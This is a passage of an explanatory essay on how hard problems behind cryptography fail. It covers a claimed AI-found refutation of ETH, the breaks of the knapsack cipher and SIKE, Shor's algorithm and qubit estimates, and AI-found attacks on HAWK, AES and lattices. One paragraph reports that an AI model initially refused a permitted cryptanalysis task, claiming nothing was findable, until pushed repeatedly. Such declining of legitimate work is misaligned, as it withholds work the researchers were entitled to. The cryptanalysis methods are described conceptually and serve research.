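*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one of the methods in OpenAI's paper with three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on", and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Counting the solutions would be easier if the rules shared no switch, because the algorithm could count them separately for each group of switches and multiply the results. The algorithm adds a variable, T. As T goes from 0 to 1, switch 3 gradually replaces switch 2 in the second rule. The count, treated as a formula in T, is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the two rules are separate, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the slope of −2, the algorithm works back to T = 0, where the count is 5, the right answer for the original rules. Real formulas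 need many values of T, and the difficult part of the proof is keeping the total work for all of them well below 2^n.

### How far people have checked it

OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and Lean verified it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) found that the bound proved in Lean, which has the square of log log n in the exponent, is slightly weaker than the paper's. The weaker bound still refutes ETH if the formal statement correctly describes 3-SAT and running time.

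Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to lead an independent examination. Enter.co reports that they asked OpenAI for all its raw data and warned against treating their participation as certification. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that Stefan Szeider of TU Wien expected the proof to survive, but he too said that people had to compare the Lean statement with the paper's claim. The examination was apparently still going on when the headline *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) appeared on 7 November.

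Brunner and colleagues already treat ETH as false, while *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), another paper from November, still refers to "claimed" refutations. Two competing companies have each produced a proof with a machine-checked version, so a mistake is unlikely. There is still reason to wait for the experts, because people found flaws in Lean during 2026, and the xv6 theorem was valid but did not mean what its authors wanted.

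### Why P may still differ from NP

The new running time is much closer to brute force than to polynomial time. If we generously assume that the constant hidden in the O is 1, the new method takes about 2^706,000 steps on a formula with a million variables. Brute force takes 2^1,000,000 steps, and an algorithm that ran in n^3 steps would take about 2^60. P equals NP only if a polynomial-time algorithm like the last one exists.

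The hidden constant is probably much larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 3, the bound would beat brute force only for formulas with more than about 10^126 variables, and with a constant of 10, only above 10^3,517. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no improvement until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which is too large a formula for anyone to write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds, under a simplified model of the computation required, that algorithms of Anthropic's type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. These are limits on what the present proofs guarantee, and better algorithms may follow.

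Brunner and colleagues show that much of the theory built on ETH still holds under an older conjecture, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. Stated for 3-SAT, the conjecture is that no algorithm solves the problem in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent grows faster than n raised to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. Brunner and colleagues also list weaker conjectures to adopt if this one fails too. One allows much faster algorithms, as long as the exponent still grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the formula's length, such as its square root.

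One-way functions can also exist if ETH is false. An attacker can rewrite inverting f as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs roughly one variable for every gate in a circuit that computes f. Suppose a cipher with a 128-bit key needs 10,000 gates. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new method would take about 2^7,300 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key. Tamindir, citing TechCrunch, reports that when Williams asked OpenAI whether the result affected encryption, the company replied that it had checked and was reasonably sure it did not.

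The definition of a one-way function also requires much less than ETH. A function that took 2^√n steps to invert on average would be one-way, even though its difficulty would be far less than exponential. If the refutation is correct, it does rule out one very strong kind of function, because an attacker could invert any f whose circuit grows only in proportion to n in fewer than 2^(εn) steps, for every fixed ε > 0, once n is large enough.

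The refutation does more to weaken the reasons people give for believing in hardness. Experts trusted ETH for 27 years, largely because nobody had found an algorithm that contradicted it, and much of the case for one-way functions is likewise that nobody has found a way to invert the candidates. ETH was easier to refute, since a modest improvement on one problem was enough. To show that no one-way functions exist, somebody would have to find a way to invert every candidate, including Levin's.

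## Problems thought hard that new algorithms solved

People have found fast ways to solve several problems that particular ciphers relied on, though nobody can invert every candidate one-way function. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key ciphers in 1978, and it was broken four years later.

### The knapsack cipher

Merkle and Hellman used the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would prove that P equals NP. The best general method known at the time took about 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers, or 2^100 steps for 200 numbers.

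Some lists are easy. In the list 3, 5, 11, 20, each number is larger than the sum of those before it. A total of 34 must include the 20, because the other three add up to only 19. That leaves 14, which must include the 11, and then the 3. The merchant's partner keeps a list like this private and publishes a disguised version. She multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 61:

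| Private number | Times 17 | Public number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 51 |
| 5 | 85 | 24 |
| 11 | 187 | 4 |
| 20 | 340 | 35 |

The public numbers do not have the easy pattern in any order. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the merchant adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and sends the total, 90. Her partner undoes the disguise by multiplying by 18, which works because 17 × 18 = 306 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 61. She divides 18 × 90 = 1,620 by 61 and gets a remainder of 34, which she can solve with her private list.

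In 1982 Adi Shamir showed that this disguise leaks. Multiplying by 18 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 61 amounts to multiplying by 18/61, about 0.29508, and keeping only what comes after the decimal point. The smallest private numbers are tiny compared with the divisor, so the right multiplier must bring their public versions to just above a whole number. An attacker who knows neither 18 nor 61 can search for a multiplier that does this. Only six short ranges between 0 and 1 bring both 51 and 24 to within a tenth above a whole number, and trying them soon turns up 0.295:

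| Public number | Times 0.295 | After the decimal point |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 15.045 | 0.045 |
| 24 | 7.080 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 1.180 | 0.180 |
| 35 | 10.325 | 0.325 |

The last column is an easy list again. The attacker multiplies the merchant's total by 0.295, gets 26.55, and keeps the fractional part, 0.55. This equals 0.325 + 0.18 + 0.045, so the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1. The attacker's key works as well as the partner's, though it is a different key.

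A real key leaves far too many ranges to list. Shamir realized that a few of the public numbers are enough to determine the multiplier, and that a new method by Hendrik Lenstra could find it in polynomial time. Merkle then offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a stronger version that repeats the disguise. In 1984 Ernest Brickell broke a version with 40 layers of disguise in about an hour on a supercomputer.

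Both attacks worked only on the lists that Merkle and Hellman's recipe produces. Each of these lists has an easy list hidden inside it, because without one the recipient could not read the messages sent to her. The general knapsack problem is as hard as it was before.

### SIKE

SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for post-quantum encryption, was based on a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. It uses elliptic curves and maps between them called isogenies. An elliptic curve is the set of points that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. An isogeny maps one curve to another and preserves this addition, so the image of P + Q is the sum of the images of P and Q.

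The merchant and her partner start from the same public curve. Each takes a secret walk of many small isogenies and publishes the curve where it ends. In SIKE's smallest version, one of the walks has 137 steps with three choices at almost every step, which allows about 2^217 walks. An attacker who searches from both ends needs about 2^109 steps and an impractical amount of memory. The designers considered this attack about as hard as finding a 128-bit AES key.

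To agree on a key, the merchant has to repeat her own walk from the curve where her partner's walk ended. To make this possible, her partner takes two agreed points, P and Q, on the starting curve and publishes their images under the partner's secret map. Because the map respects addition, these two images determine the image of every combination aP + bQ. In the smallest version, anyone listening can therefore work out the image of any of 2^432 points.

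In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a way to exploit this using a theorem by Ernst Kani about surfaces built from pairs of elliptic curves. The attacker guesses a small part of the walk and uses the published points to construct a chain of maps between such surfaces. Kani's theorem guarantees that the last surface splits into two separate curves if the guess is right, and it almost certainly does not split otherwise. The attacker can therefore check the walk a little at a time, as if a combination lock clicked at every correct digit, and needs only a few hundred tests instead of a search through 2^109 possibilities.

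AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) reports that the attack on SIKE took an hour on a standard PC. NIST had moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition only weeks before the attack.

Kani published his theorem in 1997, fourteen years before Jao and De Feo proposed their protocol. An attacker who knew both subjects well enough could have broken the protocol on the day it appeared. Christophe Petit gave a warning in 2017 when he used the published points to attack some variants of the protocol, but his method did not work against the version in SIKE.

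The break did not affect isogeny schemes that publish no such points. Some cryptographers have since used Kani's theorem to speed up signature schemes of that kind.

### Factoring by finding a period

In 1994 Peter Shor discovered that a quantum computer could break RSA in polynomial time. It would factor the large number in the public key by finding the period of a function, a problem that looks unrelated to factoring.

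To factor 15, list the powers of 2 and keep the remainders after dividing by 15:

1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...

The list repeats every four steps, so its period is 4. This means that 2^4 − 1 is a multiple of 15, and it splits into two parts:

2^4 − 1 = (2^2 − 1) × (2^2 + 1) = 3 × 5

In larger cases, the two parts usually contain other factors too, as with the product 1081 from the previous section. When the powers of 7 are divided by 1081, the remainders repeat every 506 steps, so half the period is 253. Dividing 7^253 by 1081 leaves 988. The numbers on either side of it are 987 = 21 × 47 and 989 = 43 × 23. Euclid's method for finding common factors quickly finds that 987 shares the factor 47 with 1081, and 989 shares the factor 23. Some bases fail, such as 2, whose remainders repeat every 253 steps. Because 253 is odd, it cannot be halved, and the attacker has to pick another base.

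None of this requires a quantum computer. Mathematicians knew before Shor that finding the period would give the factors. But the period grew from 4 to 506 when the product grew from two digits to four, and for a 2,048-bit number it can have about 600 digits. No known method lets an ordinary computer find it without an enormous amount of work.

A quantum computer can find the period without going through the list. For 15, the procedure is:

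1. Put a register into an equal combination of the exponents 0 to 15, and calculate the remainder of 2^x for all of them in one pass.
2. Measure the remainder. If it is 4, the register now combines only the exponents that give 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14.
3. Apply an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which turns the spacing between the exponents into a frequency.
4. Measure the register.

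The third step, the Fourier transform, is essential because measuring the register straight away would give only one of the remaining exponents at random, and the next run would probably leave a different set. The remaining exponents are four apart. For each possible outcome y, each exponent x contributes an arrow that points xy/16 of the way round a circle. For y = 4, the arrows make 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 turns, so they all point the same way and add up. For y = 1, they point in four directions a quarter turn apart and cancel out. Only the outcomes 0, 4, 8 and 12 remain possible, each with a probability of one in four.

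Dividing the outcome by 16 gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the result is 1/4 or 3/4, its denominator is the period. The other two results don't give the period, but anyone can check a candidate period with a single calculation and run the machine again if the candidate is wrong.

*Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this reduction from factoring to period finding and applies it to RSA-2048, which uses a 2,048-bit number. Its resource counts assume a noiseless circuit.

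### Factoring on ordinary computers

The best known method of factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer is the general number field sieve. Mathematicians measure such methods with the expression

exp(c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1−a))

where N is the number to factor. With a = 1 this is exponential in the length of N, and with a = 0 it is polynomial. The sieve appears to achieve a = 1/3, but nobody has proved this without unproved assumptions. Until recently the best proven bound was a = 1/2, which Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance established in 1992.

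On 25 November 2026 Google published a proof by Cogentic, a system of AI agents, that claims to bring the proven bound down to a = 1/3, with c = 105. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that Google had not yet released the files for checking the proof by machine, and that the work does not break RSA in practice. Putting the constants into the formula, and ignoring smaller terms, shows how far it is from doing so:

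| Method | a | c | Steps for a 2,048-bit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number field sieve, unproved | 1/3 | 1.92 | about 2^117 |
| Lenstra and Pomerance, 1992 | 1/2 | 1 | about 2^146 |
| Cogentic, claimed in 2026 | 1/3 | 105 | about 2^6,400 |

The new bound is better than the old one only for numbers of more than about 18 trillion digits.

AI has helped more directly with factoring records. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, in September 2026. By the same formula, factoring a 2,048-bit number with the sieve would take about 35 billion times as much work.

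### From mathematics to engineering

Only the difficulty of building a quantum computer protects RSA from attack by one. Errors occur too often in physical qubits, the units that store quantum information, for a long calculation to work. Engineers therefore plan to combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, whose errors the machine can detect and correct. They measure the size of a calculation in Toffoli gates, operations that flip one bit if two others are both 1, because performing these reliably takes more time and hardware than most other operations.

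In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million noisy physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. Their design needed about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million physical qubits of the same quality, running for less than a week. Jacobs, in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*, attributes the saving to approximate arithmetic and denser storage of error-corrected qubits. The 2025 design needs only about 1,400 logical qubits, but more than twice as many Toffoli gates as the 2019 design.

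Later estimates were lower still because they were for different machines. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimate had fallen to 100,000 physical qubits by February 2026, and that the Californian company Oratomic then gave a figure of 10,000. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, explain that the first estimate relies on a more efficient family of error-correcting codes and the second on neutral atoms, and that the running times differ.

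Londe (October 2026) estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that about 23,000 "cat qubits" could do it in 3.14 days. A cat qubit consists of photons held in an oscillator. Adding photons makes the qubit exponentially less likely to flip between 0 and 1 but somewhat more prone to another kind of error.

| Estimate | Assumed machine | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million |
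| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | under 1 million |
| February 2026 | More efficient error-correcting codes | about 100,000 |
| Oratomic, 2026 | Neutral atoms | about 10,000 |
| Londe, 2026 | Cat qubits | about 23,000 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. They assume the same hardware and show a twentyfold fall in six years. The other three rows combine better algorithms with more optimistic assumptions about what engineers can build.

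### AI-designed circuits

Gidney's 2025 circuit replaces direct calculation with 2,048-bit numbers by calculation with their remainders after division by each of about 21,000 small primes, and combines these remainders at the end. Each prime needs its own table lookups, but all the primes use the same address. Sharma and Lau noticed that a single lookup could therefore return the entries for several primes at once. With this and other changes, they reduced the circuit's Toffoli gate count from about 6.5 billion to 2.55 billion, using 1,806 logical qubits.

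Later in November, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, brought the total below a billion with about 2,500 logical qubits. They used GPT-6 Astra to generate the main improvements and checked the results themselves. Some errors in these circuits are too rare for random simulation to find, so they calculated an upper limit on their probability. They also used two separate programs to check six of the circuits gate by gate.

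This is probably the AI-assisted paper of 23 November that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, makes replacing RSA more urgent. But it mainly reduces the number of Toffoli gates and hardly changes the minimum size of the machine. Its smallest circuit needs 1,306 logical qubits, only 17 fewer than Gidney's smallest. The circuits with the fewest Toffoli gates also need many more of the gates that are easier to run, nearly ninety per Toffoli gate compared with about thirteen in the smallest circuit. Li and colleagues leave the layout of physical qubits to future work, so nobody yet knows how much time the new circuits would save on a real machine.

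### The machines that exist

The largest number that a quantum computer has factored "without cheating" is 15, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*. This record is a poor measure of progress because most of the difficulty lies in getting error correction to work. Once it works, engineers can build larger machines by repeating the same parts. Cloudflare notes that, even by conservative estimates, quantum computers would break RSA-2048 less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring.

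Londe's main estimate assumes that a cat qubit goes about 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1. UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days* reports that researchers at Alice & Bob, the company behind the estimate, have achieved 44 minutes. Londe calculates that one hour would still be enough, though the extra error correction would raise the total from about 23,000 qubits to 45,000. Making tens of thousands of qubits work together is harder. The largest array of qubits so far holds 6,100 atoms, and it could not run such a calculation.

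Cloudflare assumes, in what it calls a wild guess, that the number of superconducting qubits in a machine doubles every eighteen months. At that rate, engineers would reach 20 million qubits in 2052 but one million in 2045, so the better algorithms in Gidney's paper alone brought the date forward by seven years. Samuel Jaques, who tracks this hardware at the University of Waterloo, expects that superconducting machines will always need more than 242,000 qubits for the task. Nobody has proved such a minimum, and his estimate covers only one kind of machine.

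### Inferring the next break from past ones

These cases might suggest that every public-key scheme will eventually be broken. Each scheme failed through a structure it needed in order to work. The partner could not have read messages without the hidden easy list, or agreed on a key without the landmarks. RSA decrypts correctly only because powers repeat, and Shor's algorithm exploits the same repetition. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that any structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret is also clean enough to let an eavesdropper find that secret, in which case we would live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt.

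This is a conjecture, and some schemes with a lot of structure have lasted. RSA has resisted ordinary computers since 1977, provided the keys are long enough. McEliece, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes, is almost as old. AI Frontiers reports that an attack published in August 2026 pushed its estimated strength below NIST's thresholds, but finding the key still takes a great deal of computation. Symmetric ciphers don't need this kind of structure, and quantum computers are generally known to offer only the much smaller speed-up of Grover's algorithm against them.

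The number of past breaks does not give the probability of another, partly because that number depends on what one counts. Shor's algorithm could count as one new idea or as dozens of broken schemes, since with small changes it also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. And the count leaves out any breaks that intelligence agencies have kept secret.

A scheme's age matters too. Suppose that half of all new schemes have a flaw, and that cryptanalysts have a 20% chance of finding such a flaw each year. A scheme that has survived t years is then flawed with probability

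0.8^t / (1 + 0.8^t)

Suppose a new scheme has a 50% chance of being flawed, and cryptanalysts have a 20% chance each year of finding the flaw if there is one. If they find nothing, the chance that the scheme is flawed falls to 25% after five years and about 1% after twenty. But if the chance of finding the flaw is only 1% a year, a scheme that has survived twenty years still has a 45% chance of being flawed. Survival is therefore good evidence against flaws that cryptanalysts would find quickly, but poor evidence against flaws that can only be found with an obscure theorem from another field. We cannot tell from the historical record how many flaws of the second kind remain.

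Most claims to have broken an important scheme are wrong. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for lattice problems close to those that the new post-quantum standards rely on. According to Cloudflare, experts took ten days to find the error that invalidated it. After an earlier claim about RSA, Schneier on Security's *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer* (2023) advised betting against new techniques, but added that this bet will someday be wrong.

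AI may also raise the yearly chance of finding a flaw. AI Frontiers estimates that perhaps a few hundred researchers work on each branch of post-quantum cryptography, and argues that AI can follow up many more leads than they can. An attack is also easy to check, because it either recovers the key or does not, so cryptanalysis is a good subject for training AI models. If this is right, decades of human failure to break a scheme are a weaker guide to how long it will last.

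## Attacks that weaken a problem without solving it

Most successful attacks on a cipher reduce the work needed to break it without making it easy to break. Each one lowers the cipher's bits of security, while faster computers raise the number of bits an attacker can overcome. The cipher fails once that number reaches the cipher's remaining bits of security, which can happen even if nobody finds a polynomial-time method.

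### RSA-129

In August 1977, Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the readers of *Scientific American*. He printed a message that RSA's inventors had encrypted using a 129-digit product of two primes, now known as RSA-129. The inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read it. One of them, Ron Rivest, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors in April 1994. The message was "The Magic Words are Squeamish Ossifrage". About 600 volunteers had worked on the factoring for eight months, using about 1,600 machines.

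Rivest had assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder in a nanosecond, far faster than any computer of 1977. In 40 quadrillion years, it could do about 10^33 of these multiplications. The 1994 calculation took about 1.6 × 10^17 machine instructions, or 7.5 billion a second over the eight months. Multiplying numbers that long takes many instructions, so the volunteers' machines combined were slower than the one Rivest imagined. Better algorithms therefore account for the whole gap between his estimate and the eight months.

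But the estimate was far too high even for its time. When Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA in 1978, their paper described a much faster method by Richard Schroeppel, which factors a number N in about

exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

operations. For RSA-129 this is about 6 × 10^17, which would take 19,000 years at the paper's assumed speed of a million operations a second. The volunteers finished about 29,000 times sooner. Their machines together were about 7,500 times as fast as the one in the paper, which leaves a factor of only about four for better algorithms. (The real factor is larger, because an operation on long numbers takes several instructions.) Measured against the best method known in 1978, then, most of the gap came from more and faster machines.

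Each figure was the amount of work a particular method required, not the minimum for all methods. RSA survived because its users could move to longer keys. The 2,048-bit numbers in use today have 617 digits.

### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had found. The more damaging attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine that NIST had advanced to the third round of a competition for new signature schemes.

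HAWK hides an ordinary grid of whole-number points. In two dimensions, the private key might be the pair of arrows (2, 1) and (3, 2). Adding and subtracting copies of these two arrows reaches every point of the grid. The public key gives only their squared lengths, 5 and 13, and a number that fixes the angle between them, 8 (2 × 3 + 1 × 2). To recover the grid, an attacker looks for combinations of the arrows that have length 1. Taking x copies of the first arrow and y of the second gives a squared length of

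5x² + 16xy + 13y²

With x = 2 and y = −1, this is 20 − 32 + 13 = 1, so the attacker has found one of the grid's axes. Anyone can do this by trial and error in two dimensions, but the grid in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

A symmetry of the grid is a movement that takes every grid point to a grid point. For example, a reflection that swaps the two axes leaves (1, 1) where it is and reverses (1, −1) to (−1, 1). An attacker who could express such a reflection in terms of the public key could search the fixed points and the reversed points separately, and each set has fewer dimensions than the whole grid. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way of finding a symmetry would lead to an attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that was feasible to find until Mythos Preview found one.

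Reducing the dimension helps a great deal because the number of steps needed to find a shortest arrow grows exponentially with the dimension. By a common rule of thumb, which ignores the enormous memory required, the search takes 2^(0.292d) steps in d dimensions. For HAWK-512, the attack reduces the search to 257 dimensions, or about 2^75 steps by this rule. The designers meant HAWK-512 to be as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

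The attack has more effect on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target. Anthropic says the expected number of steps needed to find its key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, the time falls from 585 years to about five minutes. The technical paper gives a drop from 2^62 to 2^38 for each search under one way of counting, and from 2^74 to 2^52 when counting logic gates. By either count, the attack is millions of times faster than before. It still takes exponential time, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its small keys and signatures.

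Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find, develop and verify the attack. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then made it work.

The result was easy to check. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the program recovers a HAWK-256 key in a few hours, so anyone can run it and see whether the key can sign messages. He was struck that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Keyfactor reports that HAWK's team withdrew the scheme from the competition, but the Australian Computer Society reports that NIST removed it.

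### Seven rounds of AES

Mythos Preview's other attack was on a weakened form of AES that scrambles its input seven times in a row. The full version with a 128-bit key does this ten times, and cryptographers call each pass a round. Because nobody can break all ten rounds, they study versions with fewer to see how much margin is left.

It belongs to a family called meet-in-the-middle attacks, which save time by using memory. Suppose someone encrypts a text twice with DES, using two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2^112 steps. An attacker who knows both the text and its encrypted form can instead do the following:

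1. Encrypt the text with every possible first key, and store the results in a table.
2. Decrypt the encrypted form with every possible second key, and look up each result in the table.

A match gives a likely pair of keys after only about 2^57 steps. The same technique limits Triple DES to 112 bits of security.

Attacks on seven-round AES use a table of fingerprints that describe what happens in the middle rounds. One stage of the best earlier attack tried all 256 possibilities for an unknown value and looked up a fingerprint for each. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same whatever the value is. For a simpler example, the differences between 3, 8 and 6 are 5 and −2, and they stay the same if an unknown amount is added to all three numbers, so there is no need to guess the amount. The AES fingerprint is more complicated and takes longer to calculate, but further optimizations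 made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor.

The attack is still far from practical. The attacker must get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 texts of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion texts a second. Green says the attack then needs 2^89 cipher operations. Because nobody can run it, he thought it unclear how real the speed-up was. He called the attack a modest improvement on work from 2013 and considered the HAWK attack far more important.

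The model found the AES result in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to gain confidence in it. Such slow verification is a serious disadvantage of attacks that exist only on paper. Green noted that AI models are even better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones.

At first the model would not attempt the problem. It reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. It made progress only after a researcher told it several times to look for new ideas. Human researchers may also avoid ciphers with a reputation for strength. If so, a long history without breaks is weaker evidence of security than it seems.

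Anthropic also reported preliminary results on other ciphers:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier attack | Mythos Preview's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs of texts, 2^86 steps | Under 2^30 texts, less than an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | More than 2^70 pairs, 2^90 decryptions | Practical |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 texts | 2^105 texts, 200 to 800 times faster |

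The gain against LEA, a cipher for small devices, is much larger than the gain against AES. Anthropic can check the LEA result by choosing a random key and seeing whether the program recovers it. The remaining eleven rounds still protect LEA's users. Anthropic had helped academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin build CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for measuring how well AI models find such attacks. The company expects that many less-studied ciphers have weaknesses that models will soon be able to find.

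Green is more optimistic about symmetric ciphers, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle. He thinks too few people have studied public-key schemes, even the older ones, for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain.

### Half a century of attacks on McEliece

Attacks have weakened the problem behind the McEliece public-key scheme only slowly. The sender uses a public recipe to turn the message into a longer string of bits, then flips some of the bits at random. The recipient can easily correct these errors because they know a hidden structure in the recipe.

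An attacker without that knowledge can use a method that Eugene Prange described in 1962. The attacker picks as many positions in the string as the message has bits, hopes that none of them contains an error, and solves linear equations to get the message. In Robert McEliece's original 1978 proposal, the message has 524 bits, the string has 1,024, and the sender flips 50. A random choice of 524 positions avoids all 50 errors about once in 14 quadrillion tries. If each try takes about 524³ steps, the attack takes about 2^81 steps.

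Thirty years later, Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Christiane Peters reduced the work to about 2^60 bit operations and used their attack to read a message. Better algorithms had by then reduced the scheme's security by about 20 bits. The recommended sizes are now much larger. The smallest version of Classic McEliece, the modern form of the scheme, uses strings of 3,488 bits with 64 errors, and Prange's method would need about 2^143 tries.

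The August 2026 attack that took McEliece below NIST's thresholds continued this weakening. The lowest threshold is the effort needed to find a 128-bit AES key, so a scheme can fall somewhat short of it and still be far too hard for any attacker to break.

### What structure adds to a lattice problem

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices and said that unreleased Claude models had found the results. The most important paper concerns the problems that the security of two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, relies on. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures.

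Both standards use a problem called learning with errors, or LWE. Suppose the secret is the pair x = 3 and y = 5, and all the arithmetic keeps only remainders after dividing by 17. The owner publishes equations that are slightly wrong:

| Equation | Published value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + 7y | 8 | 7 |
| 11x + 4y | 1 | 2 |
| 3x + 8y | 15 | 15 |

An attacker who trusts the first two published values and solves for the unknowns gets x = 9 and y = 1, which is far from the secret. The attacker can see the mistake in the third equation, where these values give 1 instead of 15. With two unknowns, the attacker can try all 289 pairs and see which fits best. With hundreds of unknowns, trying every combination is impossible, and the best known attacks treat the task as a search for a short or nearby point in a lattice.

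Plain LWE chooses every coefficient at random. This makes it slow and bulky, so designers add structure. With four unknowns, they might choose only the first row of coefficients and derive the other three from it:

- a, b, c, d
- −d, a, b, c
- −c, −d, a, b
- −b, −c, −d, a

Each row is the previous row shifted by one place, with the sign reversed on the number that wraps around. Cryptographers call the size of such a block its degree, n, and they call the version of the problem with a single block Ring-LWE. In Module-LWE, the coefficients form a k-by-k array of these blocks, where k is the rank. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of ML-KEM, has degree 256 and rank 2. Its four blocks contain 1,024 independent coefficients, while an unstructured array of the same size would contain 262,144.

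The saving is large. Patton and Schwabe (2025) explain in *Prepping for post-quantum* that agreeing on a key with the middle version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve scheme. FrodoKEM, which uses plain LWE, needs about 31,000 bytes for a similar level of security.

Cryptographers knew that this structure might also help attackers. In 2014, researchers at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ described a quantum attack on Soliloquy, a scheme they had designed using highly structured lattices and then abandoned. Related attacks worked against other early schemes of this kind, but not against modules of rank 2 or more. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quotes a June 2026 argument that ML-KEM was not a severe risk, because no known attack that exploited such modules beat a generic lattice attack at the sizes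 in use. Five months later this was still true, but a known attack that exploited such modules did beat generic attacks at other sizes.

### The new quantum algorithm

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, published an evaluation on the day the papers came out. Several of its members had received the results two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the quantum algorithm solves certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in about

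n^(poly(k) × log n)

steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this is n^(O(log n)), which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. Such a function grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Doubling n from 256 to 512 turns 2^n from 2^256 into 2^512, but turns n^(log2 n) only from 2^64 into 2^81.

Before the paper appeared, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result was correct, nobody could still consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. After reading it, he added that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence on the rank (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

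The rank matters because ML-KEM gets its stronger versions by raising it from 2 to 3 and then 4, while the degree stays at 256. To see the effect, suppose that an attack which ignores the structure takes 2^(nk/4) steps, and that the polynomial in the new attack is simply k². Neither formula is the real one, but together they show the pattern:

| Degree n | Rank k | Attack that ignores the structure | New attack |
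|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 2^128 | 2^256 |
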